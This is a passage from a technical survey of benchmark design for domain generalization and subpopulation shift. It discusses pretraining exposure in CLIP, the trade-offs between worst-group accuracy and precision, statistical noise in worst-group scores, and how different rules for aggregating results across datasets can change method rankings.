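RSC rises from seventh place to second, while Fishr and SagNet fall below ERM. The new protocol also uses fewer hyperparameter trials, and it uses two test domains at a time on NICO++ and DomainNet. The extra test domains cannot explain RSC's rise, because RSC also improves on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, which still use one test domain at a time. On those three datasets, it goes from 0.6 points behind ERM to 2.1 points ahead with MoCo-v2.

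MMD's rise to fifth place probably has another cause. Yu lowered the range of MMD's penalty strengths because training had failed to reduce the loss, and its DomainNet accuracy rose from 23.4% to 39.3%. In the last column, the methods ranked second to seventh are within 0.4 points of each other, so their order means little.

Yu also trained the algorithms from scratch on DomainNet and NICO++, the only two datasets large enough for it. The from-scratch ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the ranking from labeled pretraining, 0.58 with the MoCo-v2 ranking and 0.60 with the MoCo-v3 ranking. With ten algorithms, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so these results only weakly support using self-supervised weights as a substitute for training from scratch. SWAD is first in every ranking, including the from-scratch one.

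### Removing drawings from web data

CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing an image's features with those of a caption for each class (zero-shot classification). It does much better on sketches and paintings than networks trained only on ImageNet. One study removed near-duplicates of test images from the pretraining data and found that CLIP still did well. However, the later paper *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, about 11 million, were drawings, paintings or other renditions.

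They therefore removed the whole style from the training data. They hand-labeled 19,000 images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and used most of them to train classifiers that separate natural images from renditions. They kept 57 million images that the classifiers confidently identified as natural and trained CLIP on them from scratch. For comparison, they also trained it on two other sets of the same size. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

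| Pretraining images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Excluding renditions from pretraining cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but hardly changed accuracy on natural images. The drop was similar for datasets from 4 million to 57 million images. The true drop may be larger, because the natural-image filter was about 98% precise and could have let through roughly a million images of other kinds.

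In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) measured how much varied pretraining helps on a domain absent from the training data, and how much more it helps to include that domain. They trained small CLIP models on natural images plus chosen styles from DomainNet, then tested them on sketches of certain classes. Accuracy was 19.5% after training on natural images alone, 30.1% after adding every style except sketches, and 44.3% when the training data also included sketches of the tested classes.

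Partial exposure did not always help. Adding sketches of other DomainNet classes lowered accuracy from 30.1% to 28.1%, possibly because the model learned to assign every sketch to one of those classes. Adding sketches of objects outside DomainNet's class list instead raised accuracy to 36.9%. Knowing that a style occurs in the pretraining data is therefore not enough to predict its effect on a score.

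### How far apart the domains are for CLIP

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, asked whether the domains in standard suites differ enough to test CLIP. They estimated the distance between each pair of domains with a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, a model designed to become less certain as inputs move away from its training data. Domains from the same benchmark clustered together. They concluded that testing on one held-out domain from these suites is too easy for large pretrained models.

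For a harder test, they fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and evaluated it on 33 other datasets, many with different classes. They measured each dataset's distance from ImageNet as the average of an image score and a text score. The image score uses the same type of model as before. The text score is the total probability CLIP assigns to the new dataset's class names when the options include the class names of both datasets.

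The combined score has a correlation of −0.76 with performance after fine-tuning, compared with −0.61 for the text score alone and only −0.10 for the image score alone. Unfamiliar classes therefore seem to account for more of the difficulty than unfamiliar-looking images. The clustering result is based on the image measure, so it is weak evidence about how hard the held-out domains are.

The best method also changed with distance. On the most distant datasets, methods that adjust only a few of CLIP's weights did best, beating zero-shot CLIP by about one or two points, while every method that fine-tuned the whole model did worse than zero-shot CLIP.

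Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet by training it to produce indistinguishable features for DomainNet images and random noise. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.5% on DomainNet's sketches, but only from 32.3% to 30.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, and a control model without the forgetting step showed half of that smaller drop. The procedure may have suppressed CLIP's knowledge of DomainNet's images more than its knowledge of sketches in general.

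After this step, their own method, CLIP-DCA, beat ordinary fine-tuning by 9.6 points on ImageNet-R. However, CLIP-DCA also trained on 595,000 captioned images that ordinary fine-tuning did not use. When both used them, the lead fell to 4.7 points.

### Separating familiar from unfamiliar images

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) split the images in five DomainBed datasets into well-matched and poorly matched groups. They scored each image by how closely CLIP's features for it matched those for the correct caption before any fine-tuning, and discarded the images with the lowest scores, many of which had wrong labels. This score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than whether the pretraining data contained a similar-looking image.

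The table shows accuracy averaged over the five datasets. MIRO keeps a network's features close to the pretrained ones, MPA averages the network's weights during training, and CLIPood keeps both weights and outputs close to CLIP's.

| Method | Well matched | Poorly matched | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| MPA | 79.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
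| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 | 75.0 |
| MIRO and MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Trained on the test domain too | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

MIRO leads MPA by 1.9 points on well-matched images but trails it by 0.6 on poorly matched ones. CLIPood's small lead over the combination of MIRO and MPA also disappears on the poorly matched images. Teterwak and colleagues argue that current methods mostly exploit pretrained features and learn little new from the training domains.

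Part of the gap arises because the poorly matched images are also harder. For example, their objects tend to be smaller. CLIPood loses 27.6 points between the two sets, but even the model trained on the test domain loses 15.2.

### Scores of vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP and GPT-4o connect images with text. The next table combines scores from *SHED* (Gan and Wei, 2026) and *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLMs for Domain Generalization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The first paper proposes SHED, which removes the average features of each style, and the second proposes RD-MLDG, which trains a model on written explanations as well as labels.

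| Model | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with CORAL | 86.2 | 78.8 | 68.7 | 47.6 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 96.2 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 33.4 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with ERM | 96.1 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 60.9 |
| CLIP with SHED | 97.6 | 85.4 | 87.7 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 97.8 | 85.4 | 90.1 | 60.5 |
| InternVL3-8B, zero-shot | 96.3 | 85.7 | 85.1 | 46.8 |
| InternVL3-8B with RD-MLDG | 98.1 | 87.0 | 91.7 | 70.7 |

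All the vision-language models score within two points of each other on PACS, so the dataset is of little use for ranking them. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) adds a test drawn from ImageNet because the usual suites have too few classes and images to evaluate models like CLIP.

Models still differ clearly in accuracy on Terra Incognita, and including it can change which method ranks higher. In Gan and Wei's results, ERM leads CoCoOp, which learns a text prompt for CLIP, by 2.0 points on average over these four datasets and DomainNet. Without Terra Incognita, CoCoOp leads by 0.2 points. Most of RD-MLDG's gain on Terra Incognita comes from ordinary fine-tuning, since training InternVL3-8B on labels alone raises its accuracy from 46.8% to 66.7%.

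The fine-tuning procedure can matter more than the choice of method. On the same five datasets, MIRO scores 9.5 points higher than ERM in Teterwak and colleagues' study but 3.0 points lower in Gan and Wei's. Most of this change comes from ERM, whose average is 11.2 points higher in Gan and Wei's study, while MIRO's is 1.3 points lower. Gan and Wei keep CLIP's text features as the classifier and fine-tune only the image network, which may preserve more of what CLIP learned in pretraining.

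GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are much stronger. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports zero-shot scores on 24 visual tasks, such as counting points and completing jigsaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the ID version and 80.6% on the OOD version, Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% and 48.7%. The ID and OOD labels refer to the task set's own split, so they do not indicate what was in these models' training data.

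Pretrained models can still struggle with specialized images. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) finds that zero-shot CLIP does poorly on iWildCam and FMoW, two of the WILDS datasets, and that fine-tuning helps substantially. In *Are vision-language models ready to zero-shot replace supervised classification models in agriculture?* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro averaged 62% on multiple-choice questions about farm images, while a smaller model trained for the task scored over 95%. That gap reflects both the unfamiliar subject and the lack of task-specific training.

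### Should benchmarks exclude pretraining?

Developers rarely train a vision model from scratch, so a benchmark that requires it may favor methods that nobody would use in practice. Teterwak and colleagues keep CLIP in their evaluation for this reason. Yu partly agrees and recommends the strongest available pretrained weights when the only goal is high test accuracy.

Prior exposure is an advantage for someone choosing a finished system. A shop that needs to classify product drawings benefits from a model pretrained on millions of drawings. But the model's score on drawings is weak evidence of its accuracy on images from a new medical scanner, which pretraining may not have covered. The realism argument therefore supports testing pretrained models, but on domains that resemble the intended use.

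When comparing learning methods, starting them all from the same pretrained weights is fairer than using different weights for each, but RSC's rise shows that the choice of shared weights can still affect the ranking. A ranking that holds across several sets of weights, like SWAD's first place, is better evidence about the method itself. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its self-supervised model performs comparably to the best caption-trained models on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

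A designer can also keep pretraining and make the test less familiar. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note in *LAION-C* that the blur, noise and compression used in ImageNet-C are already common in web images. They created six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures. Across nine models pretrained on web data, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10 on older OOD datasets. This makes it easier to tell models apart, but few applications involve such images, so the test loses some of the realism that keeping pretraining was meant to preserve.

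Checking for exposure is difficult even when the pretraining data are public. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) searched a collection of medical images for close matches to the test images in SLAKE-En. The search flagged 19.8% of the test images with one image encoder and 4.2% with another. When the training data are secret, an evaluator has to infer exposure from the model's behavior. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* (Park, Cai and colleagues, 2025) deliberately trained open models on test data and found that existing detection methods either missed the contamination or gave inconsistent results. The paper's own method changes the content of a test image and checks whether the model still answers correctly. This can reveal memorized test questions, but it is not designed to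 show whether the model has seen other images in the same style.

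## How results within one dataset become a score

Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can rank two methods in opposite orders, and other common metrics add further disagreements, because each metric counts errors differently.

### Six metrics

Let group $g$ hold $n_g$ of the $n$ test examples, let $A_g$ be the accuracy on that group, and let $G$ be the number of groups. For class $k$ of $K$, precision $P_k$ is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right:

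$$P_k=\frac{\mathrm{TP}_k}{\mathrm{TP}_k+\mathrm{FP}_k},\qquad R_k=\frac{\mathrm{TP}_k}{\mathrm{TP}_k+\mathrm{FN}_k}.$$

Recall $R_k$ is the share of examples in class $k$ that the model assigns to that class. TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence (the probability it gives to its prediction) and its accuracy. The usual procedure sorts predictions into bins by confidence, where bin $b$ has $n_b$ examples, accuracy $a_b$ and average confidence $c_b$.

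| Metric | Formula | Suits a decision where |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | $\frac1n\sum_g n_gA_g$ | The test proportions match those in use and all errors cost the same |
| Adjusted accuracy | $\frac1G\sum_g A_g$ | Every group should count equally, whatever its size |
| Worst-group accuracy | $\min_g A_g$ | The model must meet a minimum standard in every group |
| Worst-case precision | $\min_k P_k$ | Acting on a wrong prediction is costly |
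| Macro F1 | $\frac1K\sum_k\frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k+R_k}$ | Rare classes matter as much as common ones, and both misses and false alarms are costly |
| Expected calibration error | $\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\lvert a_b-c_b\rvert$ | Someone uses the probability itself, for example to decide which patients to see first |

Lower values are better for calibration error, and higher values are better for the other metrics. In SubpopBench, worst-case precision is the lowest precision across classes rather than groups, so it can miss poor precision in one group.

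The next table shows some of Yang and colleagues' CelebA results for models trained and selected with group labels. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Average accuracy | Adjusted accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-case precision | Macro F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.1 | 86.9 | 62.6 | 76.4 | 90.1 | 3.3 |
| Mixup | 95.4 | 85.8 | 57.8 | 78.5 | 90.6 | 2.5 |
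| GroupDRO | 91.4 | 92.6 | 89.0 | 61.5 | 84.9 | 8.0 |
| DFR | 91.9 | 92.3 | 90.4 | 63.2 | 85.5 | 8.9 |
| MMD | 92.5 | 68.5 | 24.4 | 90.1 | 79.8 | 3.6 |

Mixup ranks first on average accuracy, macro F1 and calibration error; GroupDRO on adjusted accuracy; DFR on worst-group accuracy; and MMD on precision. MMD rarely labels anyone blond, which makes its precision high but its worst-group accuracy very low.

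A useless model can score well on one metric. On CXRMultisite, where very few patients have pneumonia, ERM has an average accuracy of 98.3% and a calibration error of 0.3 points, but its worst-group accuracy is 0% because it finds none of the pneumonia cases.

### Which "worst"?

A designer who decides to report the worst case still has to choose what to take the minimum over. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, evaluate classifiers for tables on several binary attributes. They pair each attribute with the binary label, which gives four groups per attribute, take the lowest of the four accuracies, and then average over the attributes:

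$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{worst}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{A\in\mathcal A}\min_{g\in\{1,\dots,4\}}a_{A,g}.$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the set of attributes and $a_{A,g}$ is the accuracy on group $g$ for attribute $A$. This score can't be lower than the overall minimum, which is the lowest accuracy on any group for any attribute, and the two can rank methods differently. Suppose the attributes are sex and age. One method scores 50% on its worst group by sex and 80% on its worst group by age, so its average is 65% and its overall minimum is 50%. Another scores 60% and 62%, so its average is 61% and its overall minimum is 60%. The first method ranks higher on the average but lower on the overall minimum.

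The averaged score suits a study in which every attribute should count, but a good result on one attribute can offset a bad result on another, so it doesn't suit a user who needs a minimum level of performance for every group. Neither version covers combinations of attributes, such as older women, unless the designer also defines those combinations as groups.

Choosing between the mean and the worst group also reverses the order of two methods in Kim and colleagues' study. The study compares LSR, which reweights training examples, with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables. Across five tabular datasets, TabPFN has the higher mean group accuracy (73.8% to 70.8%), but LSR has the higher worst-group score when averaged over the datasets (51.7% to 47.9%).

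The order of operations also matters when averaging over repeated training runs. If a model scores 60% and 80% on two groups in one run and 80% and 60% in the next, the average of the two minimums is 60%, but the minimum of the two averages is 70%. The first figure is the worst-group score of a typical single model, and the second is the method's average score on its weakest group.

Readers also need to check which quantity a results table contains. SubpopBench's summary for models with group labels lists 28.2% for ERM on Living17. In the detailed results, that figure is ERM's average accuracy, and its worst-class accuracy is 8.7%. The summary also differs from the detailed worst-group accuracies on two medical datasets. On CXRMultisite, CRT ranks first in the summary with 65.2%, but its worst-group accuracy in the detailed results is 17.2%, and its variant ReWeightCRT leads with 27.8%. On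 MIMICNotes, DFR has 83.6% in the summary and 6.7% in the detailed results.

ERM scores 50.1% on CXRMultisite in both the summary and the main results for models without group labels. CRT's 11.7-point gain over ERM on that dataset may therefore not be a gain in worst-group accuracy.

### Noise in a minimum

A test set is a sample, so each group's measured accuracy differs somewhat from its true accuracy. If the true accuracy is $p$ and the group has $m$ test examples, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. For $p=0.8$ and $m=50$, this is 5.7 percentage points.

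Errors in both directions tend to cancel in an average, but a minimum selects the lowest measurement, often from a group whose measured accuracy is below its true accuracy by chance. The table shows the expected worst-group accuracy when every group has a true accuracy of 80%, using a normal approximation and assuming that the groups share no examples.

| Number of groups | 50 test examples per group | 200 test examples per group |
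|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.8% | 78.4% |
| 4 | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| 8 | 72.0% | 76.0% |

With eight groups of 50 examples each, the measured score falls 8 points below the true one on average, even though the model's true performance is the same on every group. Using four times as many examples per group halves this shortfall. Averaging minimums over several attributes, as Kim and colleagues do, makes a score less variable but doesn't remove the bias in each minimum.

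On a small test set, the bias lowers worst-group accuracy more for methods that perform evenly across groups, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose one method has a true accuracy of 80% on all eight groups, and another has 76% on one group and 95% on the other seven. The first method's true worst-group accuracy is 4 points higher, but with 50 test examples per group, its expected score is 72%. The second method's expected score stays close to 76% because its weak group almost always has the lowest measured accuracy, so the second method will usually rank higher.

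Results from several random seeds do not reveal this problem, because the seeds change the model but not the test images. The CelebA test set has 180 photographs of blond men. If they are the worst group, ERM's worst-group accuracy of 62.6% has a standard error of about 3.6 points from sampling those photographs, while the spread that Yang and colleagues report over seeds is 1.5. Each photograph then counts for 0.56 points, so the 1.4-point difference between DFR and GroupDRO corresponds to fewer than three photographs.

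Comparing methods on the same images reduces noise, because an unusually hard image tends to lower every method's score. An evaluator can estimate the uncertainty of the difference between two methods by repeatedly resampling test examples within each group and recomputing each method's worst-group score.

Another option is to split the test data, find the worst group on one half and measure its accuracy on the other. This removes the bias from picking a group that scored low partly by chance, but it leaves fewer examples for each step and may pick the wrong group.

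### Tied scores on NICO++

SubpopBench's NICO++ column looks like an extreme case of this noise. Without group labels, CRT and ReWeightCRT both score 33.3 ± 0.0, JTT, ReSample and Focal all score 30.6 ± 2.3, and ReWeight scores 25.0 ± 0.0. Mixup and LISA also tie, at 30.0 ± 4.1, but without group labels they tie on every dataset.

Very small test groups would explain the repeated values, since a group of three images has only four possible accuracies. The planned size of 50 test images for each of the 360 combinations of class and setting seems to rule out such small groups, but accuracy on 50 images is always a multiple of 2%, so it cannot be 33.3% or 25.0%.

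Some groups must have fewer than 50 images, which resolves the contradiction. With 50 images in every combination, the test set would have 18,000 images, but Yang and colleagues list 17,483. A group of 12 images could produce both values, with four correct for 33.3% and three for 25.0%. So could two separate groups of three and four images, with one correct in each.

The other ties fit the same values. Two runs at 33.3% and one at 25.0% average 30.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Dividing that by the square root of three gives a standard error of 2.3. This suggests that the figures after the ± in this column are standard errors, although Yang and colleagues describe them as standard deviations.

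However, at most 13 of the 360 groups can have 12 or fewer images, because each group that small is at least 38 images short of 50, and all the groups together are only 517 short. The minimum over all 360 groups can still come from one of these small groups in run after run.

Whether a score of 33.3% shows a real weakness depends on the size of the group. Average accuracy on NICO++ is about 85%. If a method's true accuracy on a group were also 85%, it would score 33.3% or less about 6% of the time with three images in the group, but less than one time in 10,000 with 12. The same score on 12 images would therefore be strong evidence that the group is hard. If all 360 groups had 50 images and a true accuracy of 85%, the expected minimum would be roughly 70%, so the reported scores of 25% to 38% imply that some groups are either very small or much harder than average. Publishing the size of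 each method's worst group alongside its accuracy would distinguish these cases.

The worst-group accuracy column is weak evidence for a ranking. DFR scores highest at 38.0%, 3.0 points above ERM, but both figures have an uncertainty of about 4 points over seeds. On adjusted accuracy, which averages all the groups, DFR is second-lowest at 82.4%, 2.5 points below ERM, with uncertainties of only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

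### Why precision can fall as the worst group improves

Yang and colleagues find that, across the models in SubpopBench, worst-group accuracy rises with adjusted accuracy but falls as worst-case precision rises. They call this a fundamental trade-off.

An invented example shows how it can arise. A classifier gives each of 1,000 photographs a score for blond hair and labels the person blond if the score is above a threshold. Because the training data contained few blond men, they get lower scores than blond women. The table compares a high threshold with a low one.

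| People labeled blond | Cautious threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Blond women (80) | 72 | 76 |
| Blond men (20) | 8 | 17 |
| Women who are not blond (500) | 10 | 40 |
| Men who are not blond (400) | 8 | 32 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 40.0% | 85.0% |
| Adjusted accuracy | 81.5% | 91.0% |
| Average accuracy | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| Precision for "blond" | 81.6% | 56.4% |

Lowering the threshold adds 67 people to those labeled blond, and only 13 of them are blond. Since 19% is well below the original precision of 81.6%, precision drops. Worst-group accuracy hardly registers the 54 new false alarms, because they are a small fraction of two large groups. With $\pi$ as the share of blond people, $R$ as recall and $F$ as the share of other people whom the model wrongly labels blond,

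$$P=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}.$$

When $\pi=0.1$, each percentage point of $F$ adds nine times as many people as a point of $R$.

Training on balanced classes has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. If blond people make up 10% of the population but 50% of the reweighted training data, the model's odds for "blond" are nine times too high, so it gives a 50% probability to a photograph whose true probability is 10%. This lowers precision and worsens calibration.

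The real results fit this explanation on two datasets but not on a third. The table shows the change from ERM to GroupDRO when group labels are available. AUC does not depend on a threshold, so it helps show whether a method separates the classes better or mainly moves the threshold.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-case precision | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 62.6 → 89.0 | 76.4 → 61.5 | 98.4 → 98.1 | 3.3 → 8.0 |
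| CheXpert | 50.2 → 74.5 | 37.6 → 28.3 | 84.8 → 86.0 | 8.6 → 21.1 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 → 78.6 | 60.7 → 70.9 | 91.0 → 95.5 | 12.9 → 9.1 |

GroupDRO hardly changes AUC on CelebA and CheXpert, so its gain on the worst group comes mostly from accepting more false alarms. On Waterbirds, it separates the classes better, and precision and calibration improve along with performance on the worst group. A model that relies less on the background finds more waterbirds on land and mistakes fewer landbirds on water for waterbirds.

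Across the 19 methods with detailed results, the correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision is about −0.58 on CelebA and +0.79 on Waterbirds. The two metrics therefore do not always conflict, though they commonly do when one class is rare and methods mainly change the balance between errors.

In CheXpert, the rarer class is X-rays with no finding, which make up about 10% of the images. Only 28.3% of the X-rays that GroupDRO labels as normal are normal, compared with 37.6% for ERM. A hospital that used either model's label to send patients home would miss many diseases. A larger share of its "normal" results would be wrong with GroupDRO, even though GroupDRO has higher worst-group accuracy.

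Yang and colleagues also describe the correlation between worst-group accuracy and calibration error as negative, which would mean that the two improve together, since lower calibration error is better. Both do improve for GroupDRO on Waterbirds. On CelebA, however, most methods with high worst-group accuracy have higher calibration errors than ERM, so the direction of this relationship also depends on the dataset.

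A benchmark that reports precision at one fixed threshold can penalize a method for a threshold that users could change. The comparison would be fairer if the benchmark reported the best worst-group accuracy each method can reach at a required precision. Before measuring calibration, a designer can correct the predicted probabilities for the class proportions in use.

### Adjusted accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the gap

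In Pan and colleagues' experiments on how to divide training data among groups, worst-group accuracy rose with adjusted accuracy, and the gap between the best and worst groups shrank. They chose adjusted accuracy as the objective for their calculations because it changes smoothly with the training mix. Worst-group accuracy has no defined slope at points where a different group becomes the worst.

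They also tested whether this substitution lowers worst-group accuracy. Starting from one mix of synthetic Waterbirds images, they added data in the direction expected to raise either adjusted accuracy or worst-group accuracy fastest. After 15 steps, worst-group accuracy was 83.9% with the first direction and 84.3% with the second, a difference smaller than the standard deviation over three seeds. In all 12 combinations of dataset and starting mix, the direction based on adjusted accuracy gave higher worst-group accuracy than moving toward equal groups.

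Part of this agreement is arithmetic. With four groups, raising the worst group's accuracy by 10 points raises adjusted accuracy by 2.5 points and narrows the gap by 10, if nothing else changes. With the 360 groups of NICO++, the same improvement raises adjusted accuracy by only 0.03 points, so worst-group and adjusted accuracy can disagree, as they do for DFR. They can also disagree when there are only four groups. In the CelebA results with group labels, JTT beats ERM by 7.4 points on worst-group accuracy but trails it by 0.5 on adjusted accuracy. Pan and colleagues leave open whether the two measures have a general theoretical connection.

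All three quantities come from group accuracies, so their agreement is no evidence about precision.

The gap between the best and worst groups is also a poor target by itself. A method that lowers accuracy on the best group from 90% to 70% and leaves the worst group at 60% cuts the gap from 30 points to 10 without improving accuracy on any group.

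## How scores from several datasets become a ranking

A benchmark suite produces a table of scores with a row for each method and a column for each dataset. After choosing a metric for each dataset, the designers still need a rule for ranking the methods from this table. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) describes ranking by mean score as an unspoken "utilitarian" principle of benchmarking and proposes voting rules as alternatives. The choice between them depends largely on whether a point on one dataset is worth the same as a point on another.

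### What each rule compares

Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of method $i$ on dataset $j$, and let $r_{ij}$ be its rank there, with 1 for the best. Five common rules are:

- Mean score, the average of $s_{ij}$ over datasets. A point counts the same everywhere, so one large gain can outweigh many small losses.
- Median score, the middle value of $s_{ij}$. It ignores how extreme the highest and lowest scores are, but it still sorts scores from different datasets on one scale.
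- Mean rank, the average of $r_{ij}$. It never compares points across datasets, but it treats every place as equal, whether 0.1 or 10 points separate two methods.
- Pairwise wins, the number of datasets on which one method beats another. Only the direction of each difference counts.
- Worst dataset, the minimum of $s_{ij}$. It treats 30% on one dataset as worse than 40% on another, even if the first task is much harder.

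Demšar (2006) argues in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* that averaging results across datasets is meaningless if the results are not comparable. He makes an exception for related problems, such as databases on one disease from several institutions. By that standard, averaging results over hospitals is easier to defend than SubpopBench's average over birds, online comments and chest X-rays.

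The mean also gives more influence to datasets on which methods differ widely. In SubpopBench without group labels, worst-group accuracy ranges from 62.2% to 68.7% on MIMIC-CXR and from 13.7% to 75.8% on CheXpert. The two datasets are weighted equally, but CheXpert can move a method's mean almost ten times as far.

Ranks remove this imbalance but can magnify trivial differences. On MIMICNotes, less than one point separates first place from ninth. On Waterbirds, DFR leads the next method by 11.5 points but ranks only one place higher. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of methods for correcting predicted probabilities, also notes that ranks ignore the size of an improvement, while averages give more weight to experiments with a large initial loss.

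Ye and colleagues report each method's mean accuracy and its number of gains minus losses compared with ERM, and the two measures can disagree in either direction. On the diversity-shift datasets, MMD has a lower mean than ERM (69.7% vs. 70.5%) but a count of +2, because it gains 0.2 to 0.5 points on three datasets and loses 4.3 on Terra Incognita. On the correlation-shift datasets, MMD has a higher mean (68.5% vs. 63.1%) but a count of −1, because it gains 20.8 points on Colored MNIST and loses smaller amounts on the other two.

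### SubpopBench under different rules

Yang and colleagues summarize their results without group labels by averaging each method's scores over 12 datasets. The other figures in the next table are new calculations from their published scores. The mean ranks cover 16 methods and leave out LISA, whose scores are identical to Mixup's in this setting.

| Rule | ERM | DFR | CRT | ReWeightCRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
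| Mean score | 59.9 | **66.2** | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Mean score without Waterbirds | 59.1 | 64.2 | **65.1** | 64.5 |
| Median score | 64.8 | **70.4** | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | 9.2 | 7.6 | **3.8** | 4.3 |
| Datasets won against ERM | – | 6 | **9** | **9** |
| Median gain over ERM | – | 0.5 | **3.2** | 3.0 |
| Score on worst dataset | 27.7 | 26.3 | 31.1 | **33.1** |

DFR has a slightly higher mean score than CRT, but CRT scores higher on 8 of the 12 datasets. DFR's lead depends on Waterbirds, where it is 12.7 points ahead. Without that dataset, DFR drops from first to third. It is seventh by mean rank because it scores near the bottom on several datasets where the methods score similarly.

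The comparison with ERM is similar. DFR's mean is 6.3 points higher than ERM's, but DFR beats ERM on only half of the 12 datasets. Its large gains are on CheXpert, Waterbirds, CelebA and CXRMultisite, and it trails ERM by an average of 0.6 points on the other eight. CRT's mean gain of 6.2 points is almost the same but is spread over more datasets. A developer whose data resemble Waterbirds might still prefer DFR, but one who does not know which of the 12 datasets their data resemble is more likely to improve on ERM with CRT.

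A ranking by median score can depend on very few datasets. For DFR, CRT and ReWeightCRT, the two middle scores come from MIMIC-CXR and CelebA, so the other ten datasets affect the median only by falling above or below these two. DFR ranks first because it does well on CelebA. Ranking the three methods by their worst score depends on even fewer datasets, since all three score lowest on Living17.

The table may also mix metrics, since SubpopBench's summary figures for Living17, CXRMultisite and MIMICNotes may not all be worst-group accuracies. Leaving out these three datasets increases DFR's lead over CRT in the mean from 0.2 to 1.2 points, though CRT still beats DFR on five of the remaining nine. Removing datasets can therefore help or hurt DFR, depending on which are removed.

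### Whether the differences exceed the noise

Judging by the NICO++ scores, the uncertainties that Yang and colleagues report over three seeds may be standard errors rather than standard deviations. If so, and if the runs are independent, DFR's 0.2-point lead over CRT in mean score has a standard error of about 0.4 points. If they are standard deviations, the standard error of the lead is about 0.2 points. Either way, the two methods are effectively tied. Most of the uncertainty comes from DFR's NICO++ score of 38.0 ± 3.8.

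Without Waterbirds, CRT leads DFR by 1.0 point, which is more than twice the standard error of that difference even on the less favorable reading. ReWeightCRT leads DFR by 0.3 points, which is too little to determine which of the two ranks second.

Variation across seeds shows how much a result might change with retraining on the same datasets, but not whether it would hold on new ones. For that question, Demšar treats each dataset as one observation, so the sample size here is 12. The differences between DFR and CRT vary so much across datasets that their mean has a standard error of 1.4 points.

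Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test for comparing two methods. It orders the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and gives the smallest a rank of 1. It then adds up the ranks of the datasets that each method won. With 12 datasets, the result is significant at the 5% level if the smaller sum is 13 or less. The sums are:

- CRT against ERM: 69.5 to 8.5.
- DFR against ERM: 53 to 25.
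- CRT against DFR: 44 to 34.

Only CRT's advantage over ERM passes the test, although DFR has a slightly larger mean gain. CRT's advantage would no longer pass after a correction for comparing all 15 alternatives with ERM. The test also treats the datasets as independent draws from a larger population, but Yang and colleagues chose them to cover different shifts and kinds of data.

### How an extra method changes a mean rank

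A mean rank has another weakness, which is that the order of two methods can depend on a third. Suppose A beats B on three datasets and B beats A on two. Then someone adds method C, which scores below B on every dataset but above A on the last two:

| Methods compared | Method | Rank on datasets 1–3 | Rank on datasets 4–5 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 1 | 2 | **1.4** |
| A and B | B | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
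| A, B and C | A | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| A, B and C | B | 2 | 1 | **1.6** |
| A, B and C | C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

Adding method C puts B ahead of A, although the scores of A and B have not changed. C is irrelevant to the choice, since B beats it on every dataset, but including it doubles the weight of A's losses to B.

In SubpopBench, adding a method to the comparison can reverse the order of two others. Among the 16 distinct methods, GroupDRO has a slightly better mean rank than ReSample (7.33 versus 7.42, where lower is better). Counting LISA as a 17th method puts ReSample ahead of GroupDRO (7.63 versus 7.67), even though LISA's scores only duplicate Mixup's.

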